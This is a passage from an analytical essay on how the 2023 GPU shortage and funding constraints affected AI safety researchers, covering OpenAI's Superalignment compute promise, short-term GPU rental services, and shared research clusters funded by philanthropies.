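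A good deal of evidence supports the money explanation. Wentworth wrote in July 2023 that grantmakers had told him for years that they lacked good projects to fund, and that this had reversed within the past month or two. He said he was relying mostly on word of mouth. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* reports that a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to safety researchers among others, said in September that the fund would be $450,000 a month short over the next six months. That monthly sum would have rented about 200 H100s at the one-year contract prices of the time. MATS limited its summer intake partly for lack of money, and Apollo estimated at its launch that it was $1.4 million short for its first year.

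People in the field disagreed about the cause. One of Wentworth's commenters blamed FTX for drawing many new people into the field with easy grants and then leaving them without support, so the remaining funders received far more applications than they could fund. Another had heard from staff at Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety, that they had too few qualified people to assess grants quickly. A third pointed out that Open Philanthropy had publicly raised its standards after FTX collapsed because there was less money overall. These explanations could all be right, and any of them would have left a small group waiting for money in the summer of 2023.

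Small grants also restricted which GPUs a researcher could use. One commenter calculated that the Long-Term Future Fund's median grant for AI safety in 2022 was $19,000, compared with $239,000 at Open Philanthropy. At late-2023 prices, $19,000 would have rented one A100 for about ten months, or an eight-GPU node for a little over five weeks, and most recipients also had to live on the grant. An independent researcher therefore had little reason to look for 64 linked H100s and may never have learned that they were unavailable.

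Some evidence also supports the staffing explanation. FAR wanted to hire up to five technical staff, and EleutherAI had lost experienced people to companies and new organisations. In MATS's summer programme, more participants named a lack of software engineering experience as a career obstacle at the end than at the beginning. Rocket and colleagues called mentors' time the programme's limiting constraint, and one mentor accepted nobody because no applicant was good enough. The Center for AI Safety gave its cluster a dedicated support team, which suggests that many users needed help as well as GPUs.

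But much of the staff shortage was also a shortage of money. EleutherAI kept its contributors by paying them, and FAR was considering more posts than it could comfortably fund. The shortage of mentors is the exception, because a programme can't quickly train more senior researchers however much it spends.

Money therefore explains more of what safety groups wrote in 2023 than the supply of GPUs does. The shortage probably added to their difficulties in two ways. It raised rental prices, which reduced what each grant could buy, and it prevented the few groups that could have paid for short rentals of linked nodes from getting them. The second effect may be larger than the record suggests, because a group that designed its research around one GPU, knowing it couldn't get sixteen, would have had no failed order to report.

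### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

Safety researchers inside AI companies had access to far more GPUs but had to compete with colleagues for them. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than humans. The company promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, a longtime researcher, led the team. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

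*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article based on about half a dozen anonymous sources, reports that OpenAI's safety team never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI set each team's computing budget every quarter, and the safety team's was far below the promised level. Researchers could ask for extra GPUs between budgets, but managers routinely refused this team's requests. One source said a lack of compute prevented the team's more ambitious projects, though it published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions.

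Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. A source told Kahn that it could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent at first with most of the compute in the final year. The promise also covered only compute "secured to date", meaning what OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company's compute then grew tenfold, 20 per cent of the original amount would be only 2 per cent of the new total. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's actual share at around 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. Under the most generous reading, that share could be consistent with the promise, but Kahn's sources said the team received far less than promised even when measured against the July 2023 total.

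OpenAI was reportedly short of GPUs in 2023, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #30*. With plentiful chips, it could have bought enough for both its products and its safety team. During the shortage, giving GPUs to one team left fewer for the others, which made a promise to spend a fifth of them on safety harder to keep. In this way, the shortage probably affected safety teams inside companies.

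The timing points more to internal priorities, however. Five of Kahn's sources said access became worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the staff revolted until Altman returned. Sutskever never went back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. But another source said the problems had existed from the start. When Leike left, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" in the previous few months, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By then GPUs had become easier for small customers to get, though the largest AI companies were still short of them.

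A company's safety team could be better equipped than any nonprofit even if the company broke its promise of computing power. If OpenAI obtained 25,000 H100s, half the number Pascal thought it wanted, 1 per cent of them would be 250 GPUs for a team of about 25 people. The Center for AI Safety's cluster had about as many GPUs for around 200 people, and all of them were the slower A100.

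## New ways to rent a few GPUs for a short time

In 2023 cloud companies hardly ever rented out two linked nodes for just two weeks. From that summer, two startup founders, a billionaire's nonprofit, Amazon and some investment firms began to offer smaller or shorter rentals. In each case, an intermediary leased or bought a large cluster and divided it among customers, who paid only for the time they booked. The intermediary paid for the machines all year round, even when they sat idle.

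*Bay Bridge*, an undated early post by the San Francisco Compute Company (SF Compute), gives prices that show the risk of leasing GPUs by the year and renting them out by the month. Other providers would rent out 1,024 linked H100s only for a year or more, at about $25 million a year, while SF Compute charged about $2.5 million for a month. At those prices, an intermediary would have to rent out the cluster for ten months of the year to cover its lease. Its customers would pay about $3.34 per GPU-hour instead of $2.79, a fifth more, but they could leave after a month.

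### The San Francisco Compute Company

Evan Conrad and Alex Gajewski, the two San Francisco entrepreneurs who tried to share a cluster among people like Eric Jonas, had meant to train AI models for music and audio. In a 2025 podcast interview, Latent Space's *SF Compute*, Conrad said that every provider they asked had refused to rent them a cluster for less than a year. They signed for a year, planning to use one month and sublet the other eleven. They owed about $500,000 every 30 days and had about that much in the bank, so one month without tenants would have bankrupted them.

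The founders announced in July 2023 that they had secured 512 H100s and would rent them out in small amounts. According to the Deccan Herald, they planned to borrow $25 million against the chips, and hundreds of other founders, graduate students and research organisations wrote to them. These messages are some of the best evidence that researchers wanted short rentals during the shortage, although the count comes from the founders and some who enquired may not have rented.

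It is unclear whether they ever borrowed the $25 million. At late-2023 prices for one-year contracts, $500,000 a month would have rented only about 210 to 260 H100s, so the lease Conrad described was probably smaller than the cluster they announced.

SF Compute's first cluster, Angel Island, was running when the company published the *Bay Bridge* post. Ben's Bites' *Bay Bridge by SF Compute* gives December, presumably of 2023, as the expected opening date for the second. Customers could rent for as little as two weeks.

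Setup delays are a bigger problem for short rentals than for long ones. EleutherAI's volunteers needed two weeks to get the network working on their donated cluster, which would have used up a two-week booking. Conrad told Latent Space that faults in new clusters were common. His company ran a demanding calculation on every GPU, typically for two to seven days, to find the broken parts before customers arrived.

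The company later became a broker, for example by finding two customers who each wanted GPUs for six months and combining their orders into one year-long contract. This gave it a list of buyers and sellers, which it turned into an online market. It raised $12 million for the market in July 2024, according to PYMNTS's *San Francisco Compute Co. to Build Computing Power Trading Platform*.

On this market, customers offer reserved time they don't need at a set price, and buyers state the most they will pay. Sellers cut their prices as the start time approaches, because nobody can use an hour that has passed. Conrad advised buyers to reserve one hour at a time, repeatedly, with a high limit such as $4 per GPU-hour. In 2025 they would usually have paid about $1, and would have lost their machines only if the market price rose above $4. A customer can also get out of a long contract by reselling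 the remaining time. Someone who had agreed to pay $2.50 an hour and resold at $1.80 would lose 70 cents an hour instead of the full price.

Graduate students were among Conrad's favourite customers, though he called them the worst possible customers for an ordinary GPU cloud because they finish their degrees and stop buying. Researchers with grants from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation, also used the service. Such a market suits a laboratory whose grant money expires in a few months, because the laboratory can buy a lot of computing at once without a contract that outlasts the grant. Conrad did not describe any of the research, so it is unknown whether safety groups were among these customers.

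Other marketplaces sold spare capacity. In *Amid an A.I. Chip Shortage, the GPU Rental Market Is Booming*, Mok reported in October 2024 that academic laboratories and foundations were using one called Foundry. Foundry had opened its cloud platform that August, well after the shortage eased.

SF Compute has since passed most of the risk of idle machines to others. When H100 prices fell, Conrad saw companies that had built clusters without customers sell time on his market for 40 cents an hour. Outside investors now own the clusters and SF Compute manages them, which Conrad compares to Marriott running hotels that other people own (Village Global's *Evan Conrad on the AI Compute Bubble*). eWeek's *SF Compute Raises $40M to Build Marketplace for AI Compute Capacity* put its fee at roughly 10 per cent of each transaction and the value of the hardware it managed at more than $100 million. SF Compute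 now offers anything from one node for one hour to thousands of nodes for several years.

### Voltage Park

Voltage Park, a much larger attempt, announced in late 2023 that it would rent out about 24,000 H100s. Jed McCaleb, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, financed it. *More Cloud GPUs on the Way* valued the H100s at roughly $500 million, or about $20,800 each. The average price that summer was $30,000, so the buyer either got a large discount or spent more than $500 million. A later figure makes the second explanation more likely. ChainCatcher's *Lightning AI merges with Voltage Park* (2026), citing Forbes, says that McCaleb's nonprofit, the Navigation Fund, set the company up with a grant of $900 million.

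PYMNTS described Voltage Park as a wholly owned subsidiary of the Navigation Fund, a nonprofit that would receive any profits. Some reports called Voltage Park itself a nonprofit, but it was a business that charged its customers like any other cloud company. McCaleb did not manage it. Because a grant had paid for Voltage Park, it presumably had less need than CoreWeave to show lenders a long contract before buying chips.

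Its terms suited small users unusually well:

- Customers could rent one to eight GPUs by the hour, from $1.89 for a single H100.
- They could take up to 248 on a short-term lease.
- Anyone who wanted more, up to 4,088, had to sign for a year.

Amazon was then charging about $98 an hour for a node with eight H100s, or $12.25 per GPU. At Voltage Park's lowest price, a researcher could have rented one H100 for a week for about $318. A group that needed 16 linked GPUs would have used the short-term lease. Coverage of the company's launch does not include the lease's minimum length or price.

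Voltage Park first served selected startups, including the chatbot company Character AI, and planned to admit other startups, nonprofits and research institutions in January 2024. Waits for H100s were already getting shorter by then, so even if Voltage Park opened to nonprofits on schedule, it was too late to help safety groups through the worst months of the shortage.

Neither the coverage of Voltage Park's launch nor the company's later merger announcement names a safety group as a customer. Safety groups may still have used it, since a nonprofit renting one GPU by the hour would be unlikely to make the news, but there is no basis here for counting the company as a source of computing for safety research.

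In January 2026 Voltage Park merged with Lightning AI, which makes software for building and running AI models. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Voltage Park, put the value of the combined company at more than $2.5 billion. The Navigation Fund kept a significant stake. Voltage Park said that existing contracts did not change and that the merged company owned more than 36,000 GPUs.

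### Amazon's Capacity Blocks

In October 2023, Amazon began selling short GPU bookings called Capacity Blocks. Customers could book one to 64 nodes of eight H100s each, for one to 14 days, up to eight weeks ahead (Amazon, 2023). Amazon placed the nodes close together on a fast network. The service was open to any customer, but at first only in the company's Ohio region.

Amazon owned the machines it rented out through Capacity Blocks, so it did not have to sign a lease with anyone. The fixed end date was new. When customers hold on to idle hourly machines, the provider can't tell the next customer when one will be free. Amazon knows when each Capacity Blocks booking ends, so it can sell the following days in advance. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, starts shutting machines down half an hour before the booking expires, under the current rules in its *Capacity Blocks for ML*.

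In exchange, customers must pay in full when they book, at a price that varies with supply and demand, and they can't cancel. This is awkward for a researcher whose code may not be ready on the day. However, the machines in a block don't count towards the account's limit for hourly machines, so a new customer with a low quota doesn't have to get it raised first.

A safety group could have retrained a 70-billion-parameter model on two nodes in 14 days, which was just within the launch limits. To get 64 GPUs for six hours, Jonas would have had to book eight nodes for a full day, or 1,536 GPU-hours, and would have used only a quarter of that time. At Amazon's ordinary hourly price, that day would have cost about $18,800, though this is only a rough guide because blocks were priced separately. Reserving the GPUs for a year would have cost him at least $1.49 million.

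In February 2024, Amazon extended Capacity Blocks, its service for short GPU bookings, to A100 nodes in Ohio and Oregon and to H100s in Virginia (AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML expands to P4d instances* (2024)). Tom's Hardware, relaying a report by The Information, partly credited these bookings with easing the shortage early that year. The bookings may have helped by giving customers a reason not to hold on to idle machines. Nvidia was also delivering many more chips by then, and the report doesn't separate the two effects.

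The customers Amazon quoted at the launch were the design company Canva, two AI startups and an investment firm, with no research groups among them. According to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*, mostly large organisations with substantial cloud budgets use the service. Nonprofits were eligible from the first day, but may not have known about the service or had the money for it.

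### Pools for investors' own startups

In August 2023 the venture capital firm Index Ventures arranged for Oracle to supply H100s and A100s to its youngest portfolio companies at no cost to them. Two companies were about to start using them when the Deccan Herald reported the arrangement. A larger pool, Andromeda, served startups backed by the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross and reportedly cost $100 million.

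Conrad told Latent Space that a new company can hardly ever borrow $50 million to buy GPUs, because lenders expect it to fail. An investment fund with plenty of assets can borrow the money, buy or lease the GPUs and let its startups use them. The fund then takes on the startups' credit risk, and some funds accepted shares in return. Conrad thought this had made sense at the time but would not be worth repeating, since startups had more ways to get computing power by 2025.

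Nonprofits could not join because they have no shares to sell, and an investor gains nothing financially from giving them free GPUs. A donor could have leased GPUs on behalf of several safety groups instead.

### What a nonprofit could have rented, and when

The table gives each service's terms at or near its launch.

| Service | Smallest order | Shortest term | Date available | Open to nonprofits? |
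|---|---|---|---|---|
| SF Compute | Not published | Two weeks | Probably late 2023 | No known restriction |
| Voltage Park | One H100 | One hour | January 2024, as planned | Yes, but after selected startups |
| Capacity Blocks | Eight H100s | One day | October 2023 | Yes |
| Index Ventures and Oracle | Not published | Not published | August 2023 | No |

The closed pool was the only one of these services close to launching in August 2023, when the shortage was near its worst. A nonprofit that needed linked H100s that spring or summer could not have used any of the others. By November it could have tried Capacity Blocks and perhaps SF Compute. Both would have been more useful for renting two linked nodes than for renting a single GPU, which smaller clouds already offered by the hour. None of these services helped groups that had no money for computing.

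### How short rentals held up in 2026

Conrad predicted in spring 2025 that GPUs would be heading back towards a shortage by winter. When on-demand GPUs sold out in early 2026, SemiAnalysis heard of customers dividing up and subletting their clusters, much as Conrad and Gajewski had done in 2023.

Some H100s were still on sale through SF Compute. Spheron (2026), a competitor, reported that SF Compute's listed prices in March started at $1.64 per GPU-hour, with one location at $1.75 and another at $5.00. The low prices are surprising because a one-year contract cost $2.00 to $2.70 that month. They may have applied to a few leftover hours sellers wanted to clear, and a listed price does not show how many GPUs a customer could get. The $5.00 price is perhaps a better sign of what buyers had to pay where machines were scarce. By September, SF Compute was advertising an average of $2.06.

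Lightning AI's position is less clear. In its January merger announcement, it promised "virtually unlimited" extra GPUs for short bursts of work. Weeks later, SemiAnalysis described the on-demand market as sold out, but did not say whether it had checked Lightning.

Amazon raised the price of Capacity Blocks twice, by about 38 per cent in total. The first increase, in January, was about 15 per cent and raised the price of a node with eight H200s, the H100's successor with more memory, from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in most regions. The second, in July, was about 20 per cent (The Next Web's *AWS raises GPU prices 20% as the memory crunch bites*). It also covered H100s, according to the Miami Herald. Amazon had cut the price once in 2024 and twice in 2025, and the increases partly reversed those cuts.

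Higher prices can keep some machines available by discouraging other buyers, though Amazon does not publish how often its blocks sell out. Two H200 nodes for two weeks would have cost about $26,700 after the January increase and about $32,100 if the full July increase applied. Both figures exceed the Long-Term Future Fund's median AI safety grant in 2022, which was $19,000. A well-funded nonprofit could still afford either price, and by 2026 it could also book an H100 machine smaller than a full node or reserve machines for longer. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML* gives the maximum reservation as six months.

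## Shared clusters for safety researchers: who paid, when and why

Safety funders were paying for GPUs before any of these short rentals existed. Between October 2021 and March 2022, the EA Infrastructure Fund and Open Philanthropy committed about $2.6 million to clusters for researchers at Berkeley and a few other universities. The largest shared cluster, at the Center for AI Safety, opened in February 2023, about two months before the first reports that cloud companies were restricting access to GPUs. These dates count against the claim that the shortage pushed safety funders towards hardware.

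An organization that shares a cluster among several research groups can either buy or lease the machines. If it buys them, it keeps them when a grant runs out. Hofvarpnir Studios, a small nonprofit, shared machines it owned. The Center for AI Safety shared machines it leased, and FAR.AI leased machines mainly for its own staff.

### A gaming card and three early grants

In a podcast interview recorded on 31 March 2022 with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nova DasSarma, who ran computing infrastructure at Anthropic, explained how Hofvarpnir began. Her partner, Shauna Kravec, had bought an RTX 3090, apparently to play a computer game. Friends who did safety research were struggling to get compute at their own laboratories, so the couple let them use the card by logging in to Kravec's home desktop. They thought that if one gaming card was worth this much trouble, an organisation should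 be providing compute properly.

In October 2021 the EA Infrastructure Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, gave Kravec and DasSarma $50,000. DasSarma called the fund's support "pivotal" in getting the first machines online. She put the price of an A100 at about $24,000, so the grant would have bought only two, with almost nothing left for a server to hold them. The founders bought parts and assembled the machines themselves, which went badly. One rack was a centimetre narrower than advertised, and they had to take the faceplate off a machine to make it fit. For later expansions they preferred to pay a company to assemble the machines.

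Open Philanthropy's grant was much larger. *Hofvarpnir Studios* (2022), a notice from Good Ventures, the foundation that paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, reports an award of $1,443,540 over three years, made in March 2022. The money was to create and maintain a cluster for Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory at Berkeley, and researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) would use the cluster too. An eight-GPU A100 machine cost a little under $200,000, so the grant could have bought about seven of them, or 56 GPUs, if Hofvarpnir had spent nothing on hosting, electricity or staff. But both founders had full-time jobs at Anthropic, and they were trying to hire a junior engineer to look after the machines.

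A month earlier, Open Philanthropy had recommended $1,126,160 for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university research groups. Good Ventures said the initiative would use the money to help set up an in-house cluster for CHAI, buy compute and hire a part-time system administrator. Within about two months, CHAI had gained its own cluster and a share of Steinhardt's, when few people outside the industry expected a rush to buy A100s.

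Hofvarpnir also tried to make better use of the GPUs that laboratories already had, which DasSarma said might be running only half the time. She wrote scheduling software that could send one laboratory's jobs to another's idle machines, so that Steinhardt could use CHAI's GPUs when CHAI didn't need them. Each researcher's program had to be packaged with the software it relied on so that it would run on any machine in the network. The machines were in several places and varied a good deal, which limited the size of any single job. Such a network can run many small experiments at once but is of little use for training one large model.

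DasSarma gave an example of why sharing helps. A researcher with her own A100 may use it only a fifth of the time, but she often has several experiments to run when she does, and has to run them one after another. On a shared cluster, she can run them all at once and leave the GPUs to other people for the rest of the week. This depends on people wanting GPUs at different times, but AI researchers tend to work towards the same few conference deadlines.

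### The Center for AI Safety's 256 A100s

The Center for AI Safety's cluster, with 256 A100s in 32 nodes, was several times larger than anything Hofvarpnir could have bought. According to *Accelerating AI Safety Research at Lower Cost in the Cloud* (2024), a case study by WEKA, which later supplied the cluster's storage software, the machines belonged to Oracle, and the first version of the cluster also used Oracle's storage service. The center got the machines shortly before Oracle and other companies were reported, by mid-April 2023, to be restricting GPU access.

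The price of the lease is not public, but other cloud prices give a rough range. Khandelwal and colleagues report that eight A100s reserved at Amazon for five years cost about $130,000 a year. At that rate, 32 eight-GPU nodes would cost $4.2 million a year. One anonymous buyer said Oracle had asked for $4 an hour per GPU, which would bring the total to about $9 million a year.

Open Philanthropy probably paid for most of the Center for AI Safety's cluster. It recommended $5,160,000 for the center in November 2022 (Open Philanthropy, *Center for AI Safety*, 2022) and another $4,025,729 in April 2023. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a funding profile compiled from American tax filings, shows that Good Ventures paid the center $9,185,729 in 2023, the sum of the two grants. That was about 70 per cent of the grants to the center that the profile records for 2023 and 2024. However, both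 grants were for general support, and neither notice mentions a cluster. The center also had to pay for research, teaching and advocacy, so it is unlikely to have spent $9 million a year on GPUs.

Another large donor, FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, gave the center $6.5 million in 2022, according to GZERO Media's *Hard Numbers*. By 2023 FTX was bankrupt, and the people running it were considering whether they could get the money back. Some of it may have gone into preparing the cluster, but the center could hardly count on keeping it.

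### How the center shared its GPUs

Under the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Policies*, a lead researcher, usually a professor, proposes a project, and the center's staff have to approve it before anyone runs a job. The main rules are:

- The lead researcher can add up to four collaborators without asking again.
- Approved projects have no limit on GPU-hours, but their leaders must report on progress around February, June and October, just after the deadlines of three leading AI conferences.
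- Jobs stop after 48 hours unless staff agree to a longer run.
- The scheduling software gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs.
- People on training programmes and other early-career researchers usually get access to only a few of the nodes.

Projects also have to be about safety. The center excludes work that improves the general capabilities of AI models, even if the improvement would make them safer.

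These rules suit many small experiments better than one big one. In 2023, cloud companies would rarely sell a small customer enough computing time to retrain a 70-billion-parameter model on 16 linked GPUs for two weeks. On the center's cluster, a team would have had to get special permission from staff or stop and restart the job six times. Because staff could make such exceptions and 16 GPUs were only a sixteenth of the cluster, a group with a good case had a better chance there than on the open market.

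The center warns users that they may be unable to reserve GPUs in the weeks before conference deadlines. Hofvarpnir's founders had seen Amazon's A100 machines run out at those times too. A free cluster with a few hundred users can't avoid this problem unless it keeps machines idle for the rest of the year.

The center also had trouble with storage. Steven Basart, who led its research and development, told WEKA that the original storage system could not keep up with the number of files that training jobs opened. Users kept several copies of the same data, and one user unexpectedly produced 50 terabytes of data. 70 per cent of the fast storage built into the rented GPU servers went unused. The center installed software that pooled this storage, and its storage costs fell by 90 per cent.

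WEKA credits its software with helping the number of researchers rise from 30 to more than 200. The comparison is doubtful because the 30 were people using the cluster at any given time, while the Center for AI Safety (2023) had given about 200 people access by November 2023, and they can't all have been running jobs at once. The center clearly saved money on storage, but it is harder to say how much more research this allowed.

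### How the cluster shrank after its main funder left

In October 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended a further $1,866,559 for the center and called it an "exit grant", meant to cover about a year of operations. It did not say why it was ending its support. At Amazon's reserved price, this sum would have paid for all 256 GPUs for a little over five months, with nothing left for salaries. The center would have had to find another large donor or cut back.

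At some point the Center for AI Safety reduced the size of its cluster. Its user documentation, *CAIS Compute Cluster*, lists ten Oracle servers with eight A100s each, or 80 GPUs, but the center's public page about the cluster still gives the number as 256. The documentation is more likely to be right about the later size, because users need it to plan their jobs and its totals for processors and storage also match ten servers.

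The date of the cut is uncertain. The center listed 256 GPUs in its description of its 2023 programmes, which Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc* reproduces. WEKA's case study, dated April 2024, reports test results from "an initial 10-node cluster". Either the cluster had already shrunk by then, or the center had moved only ten of its 32 nodes to the new storage.

Ten nodes would have cost about $1.3 million a year at Amazon's reserved price. The exit grant could have covered that, with about $570,000 left for everything else. The size of the grant may therefore explain the change, but the center gives no reason for it in its documentation or annual reviews. Alternatively, the Oracle lease may have come up for renewal in early 2024, when better chips were getting cheaper, or some users may have found GPUs elsewhere as the shortage eased.

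The service survived Open Philanthropy's exit. The Center for AI Safety (2024) counted about 350 researchers and 109 papers over the cluster's lifetime, including 77 papers in 2024. Many of the 2024 papers must have used experiments from 2023, when the cluster was probably at its largest, so the count is weak evidence of what 80 GPUs could support. It does show that a pooled cluster can stay useful after losing most of its machines.

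In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety's home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, still included the cluster. The center names 16 professors in five countries among those it has supported. It at one time closed applications from new outside users altogether, and its page about the cluster now invites them only from researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. It is unclear whether Schmidt Sciences also helps pay for the cluster.

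The center's users depended on a lease that somebody else paid for, so unlike a laboratory that owns its server, they could lose access if the funder lost interest. Most had no say in whether Open Philanthropy kept supporting the center's other work.

### FAR.AI's leased H100s

The nonprofit FAR.AI announced its cluster in 2023, and it was renting the GPUs at least by the time of an undated job notice, *Infrastructure Engineer*. The notice describes the cluster as running on "bare-metal H100 cloud instances", which are whole servers rented from a cloud company without the company's usual software on top. FAR.AI's staff installed and ran the software that divides the machines among researchers.

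FAR.AI had said in 2023 that partner organisations could also use the cluster. The notice is mainly about FAR.AI's own research team, which it expected to double within twelve to eighteen months. The work ranged from quick prototypes to training large open models across several nodes. One example project was setting up InfiniBand, so FAR.AI apparently had more to do before such training ran well.

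The new engineer would be FAR.AI's first employee dedicated to infrastructure, on a salary of $100,000 to $175,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, that salary would pay for six to ten H100s for a year. A small organisation that runs a cluster therefore spends about as much on wages as it would on renting one more node, which is easier to justify with ten nodes than with two.

The engineer would also follow the cloud market and help FAR.AI's leaders compare suppliers. Leasing lets an organisation switch suppliers when prices fall, and FAR.AI evidently meant to keep that option.

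FAR.AI's funders have said little about GPUs. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the organisation thanks Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences and others for commitments made in 2025. It planned to use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, start a governance team, train fellows and run more events. The extra researchers will need GPUs, but FAR.AI did not list a compute purchase among its plans.

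### Compute inside other grants

Some funders added compute to a grant for people. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative CHAI Internships* describes a $500,000 grant over two years for stipends, software and compute for CHAI's interns. The Alignment Research Center was the main funder of the project behind *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), a paper that uses an understanding of how a small model works to prove how well it performs. A mentorship programme in Cambridge paid for compute and for the project team to meet in person. Such spending rarely appears in lists of compute grants because nobody records it separately.

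In May 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended another grant to Steinhardt's laboratory, of $2,587,634 over three years, to buy compute for Steinhardt, his students and others at Berkeley (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley*, 2025). The compute could be servers or cloud time. The grant would have covered ten eight-H100 servers at about $250,000 each, before hosting and power, or, at that spring's one-year contract prices, the continuous rental of about 50 H100s for the three years.

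Commercial and public providers have helped too. IBM's *Accelerating AI safety research with a scalable cloud infrastructure* describes a safety laboratory at Harvard that needed several H100s to study models such as DeepSeek-R1. Heavy demand for Harvard's shared cluster caused delays that limited the laboratory's experiments, so it turned to IBM's cloud. IBM was advertising its own product, but its account suggests that researchers could struggle to get GPUs even at Harvard, which had more of them than almost any other university. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, well after waiting times for H100s had fallen.

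The British government has become a supplier of GPUs to safety researchers. Geodesic Research, a safety group, used government GPUs even though it has support from Coefficient Giving, a major safety funder. Its researchers wrote in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) that their work was possible only because the UK AI Security Institute gave them access to Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol. OpenAI and Anthropic gave them credits to use the companies' models.

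By far the largest grant to cover compute went to Resolution, a research organisation formerly called Sequent. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* is undated but describes Anthropic's stock-market listing as upcoming, so it is almost certainly from 2026. Resolution will get $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on how well its hiring goes and how much compute it needs. It wants compute to run AI models that help with theoretical reasoning and to do small and medium-sized experiments on GPUs. It ruled out large training runs.

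Resolution has not said how much it will spend on compute, or whether it will buy any GPUs. Even so, the conditional $52 million is about ten times the Hofvarpnir, CHAI and Berkeley grants combined. Resolution is to pass on a small part of the base grant to other safety researchers and to "shared community infrastructure", which could include a cluster.

### Testing whether the shortage changed funders' minds

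The table lists these decisions alongside the state of the GPU market. It includes general support for the Center for AI Safety because that funding probably paid for the cluster.

| Date | Decision | Owned or leased | Who could use it | GPU market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | EA Infrastructure Fund: $50,000 to Kravec and DasSarma | Owned | Pooled | 13 months before ChatGPT |
| February 2022 | Open Philanthropy: $1,126,160 for CHAI's cluster and administrator | Probably owned | Single group | 9 months before ChatGPT |
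| March 2022 | Open Philanthropy: $1,443,540 to Hofvarpnir | Owned | Pooled | 8 months before ChatGPT |
| After February 2022 | Open Philanthropy: $500,000 for CHAI interns, including compute | Unknown | Single group | Unknown |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy: $5,160,000 to the Center for AI Safety | General support | – | Month of ChatGPT's release |
| February 2023 | Center for AI Safety opens its cluster | Leased | Pooled | Two months before reports of restrictions |
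| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy: $4,025,729 to the Center for AI Safety | General support | – | Restrictions reported |
| 2023 | FAR.AI announces its cluster | Leased, by the time of the job notice | Own staff and partners | Shortage year |
| October 2023 | Open Philanthropy: $1,866,559 exit grant to the Center for AI Safety | General support | – | Severe shortage |
| May 2025 | Open Philanthropy: $2,587,634 to UC Berkeley | Unknown | One laboratory and Berkeley affiliates | Over a year after the shortage eased |
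| 2026, probably | Coefficient Giving: up to $160 million to Resolution, including compute | Unknown | Single group | Probably the second shortage |
| By September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute: time on Isambard-AI for Geodesic | Publicly owned | Pooled | Second shortage |

No grant in the table fits the idea that the shortage persuaded funders to start paying for clusters. If it had, new cluster grants should have appeared between spring 2023 and the end of 2024, allowing for slow decisions, and some funders or recipients should have mentioned that GPUs were hard to rent. The three grants that clearly paid for new clusters came at least eight months before ChatGPT's release. The Center for AI Safety could in theory have planned its cluster after the release, but it would have had to foresee a shortage that the press first reported in April 2023.

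Scarcity played some part in Hofvarpnir's founding. DasSarma told 80,000 Hours that before conference deadlines "all the compute's gone" and that researchers then couldn't get Amazon's eight-A100 machines. She was describing a seasonal shortage that already existed eight months before ChatGPT's release. She also complained more broadly that academics had much less money for computing than companies did, at a time when the most interesting behaviour appeared only in large models. The only reason Open Philanthropy gave for its grant was the cluster's usefulness for safety research.

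The Center for AI Safety's stated reason for its cluster was that large models are expensive and cumbersome to run. The closest it came to mentioning the shortage was in WEKA's case study, where WEKA wrote a heading about an "era of GPU scarcity". Basart complained that safety research had "recently become very cost prohibitive", and he wanted researchers to share one cluster because each would otherwise have to spend millions. WEKA attributed the scarcity partly to a lack of space and electricity on university campuses, which more Nvidia chips would not have solved.

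The shortage more plausibly helped existing clusters continue or grow. The center's lease must have become more valuable to its users in the summer of 2023, when a newcomer would have faced a long wait for a similar one. This may have helped the center attract around 200 people in nine months, although free GPUs would have been popular anyway. But the cluster did not grow. Open Philanthropy announced its exit while H100s were sold out months ahead, which suggests it did not think finding chips was safety researchers' main problem, though it may have had reasons for leaving that were unrelated to the cluster.

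The 2025 grant for Steinhardt's laboratory was about 80 per cent larger than Hofvarpnir's. The earlier grant ran for three years from March 2022 and had just ended, which explains the timing. Larger models and a larger research group could account for the increase. Open Philanthropy may also have learned from the 2023 shortage that a laboratory should not rely on hourly rental, but it does not say so in its notice.

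FAR.AI's cluster is the best remaining candidate for a response to the shortage, since it was announced while the shortage was under way. But FAR.AI never gave scarcity as the reason, and it made the decision itself rather than a funder doing so.

A grant notice that doesn't mention the shortage is weak evidence that the shortage played no part in the decision, because notices are often a single paragraph and funders seldom explain publicly why they chose a particular form of support. A programme officer may well have had the GPU waitlists in mind. Ownership is better documented. Hofvarpnir's machines, bought before the shortage, are the only GPUs in the table that a safety nonprofit definitely owned. During and after 2023, the clusters with known arrangements ran on machines leased from cloud companies or provided by a government, so there is no visible sign that the shortage pushed safety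 groups towards buying.

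## Whether funders should give money or computing hardware

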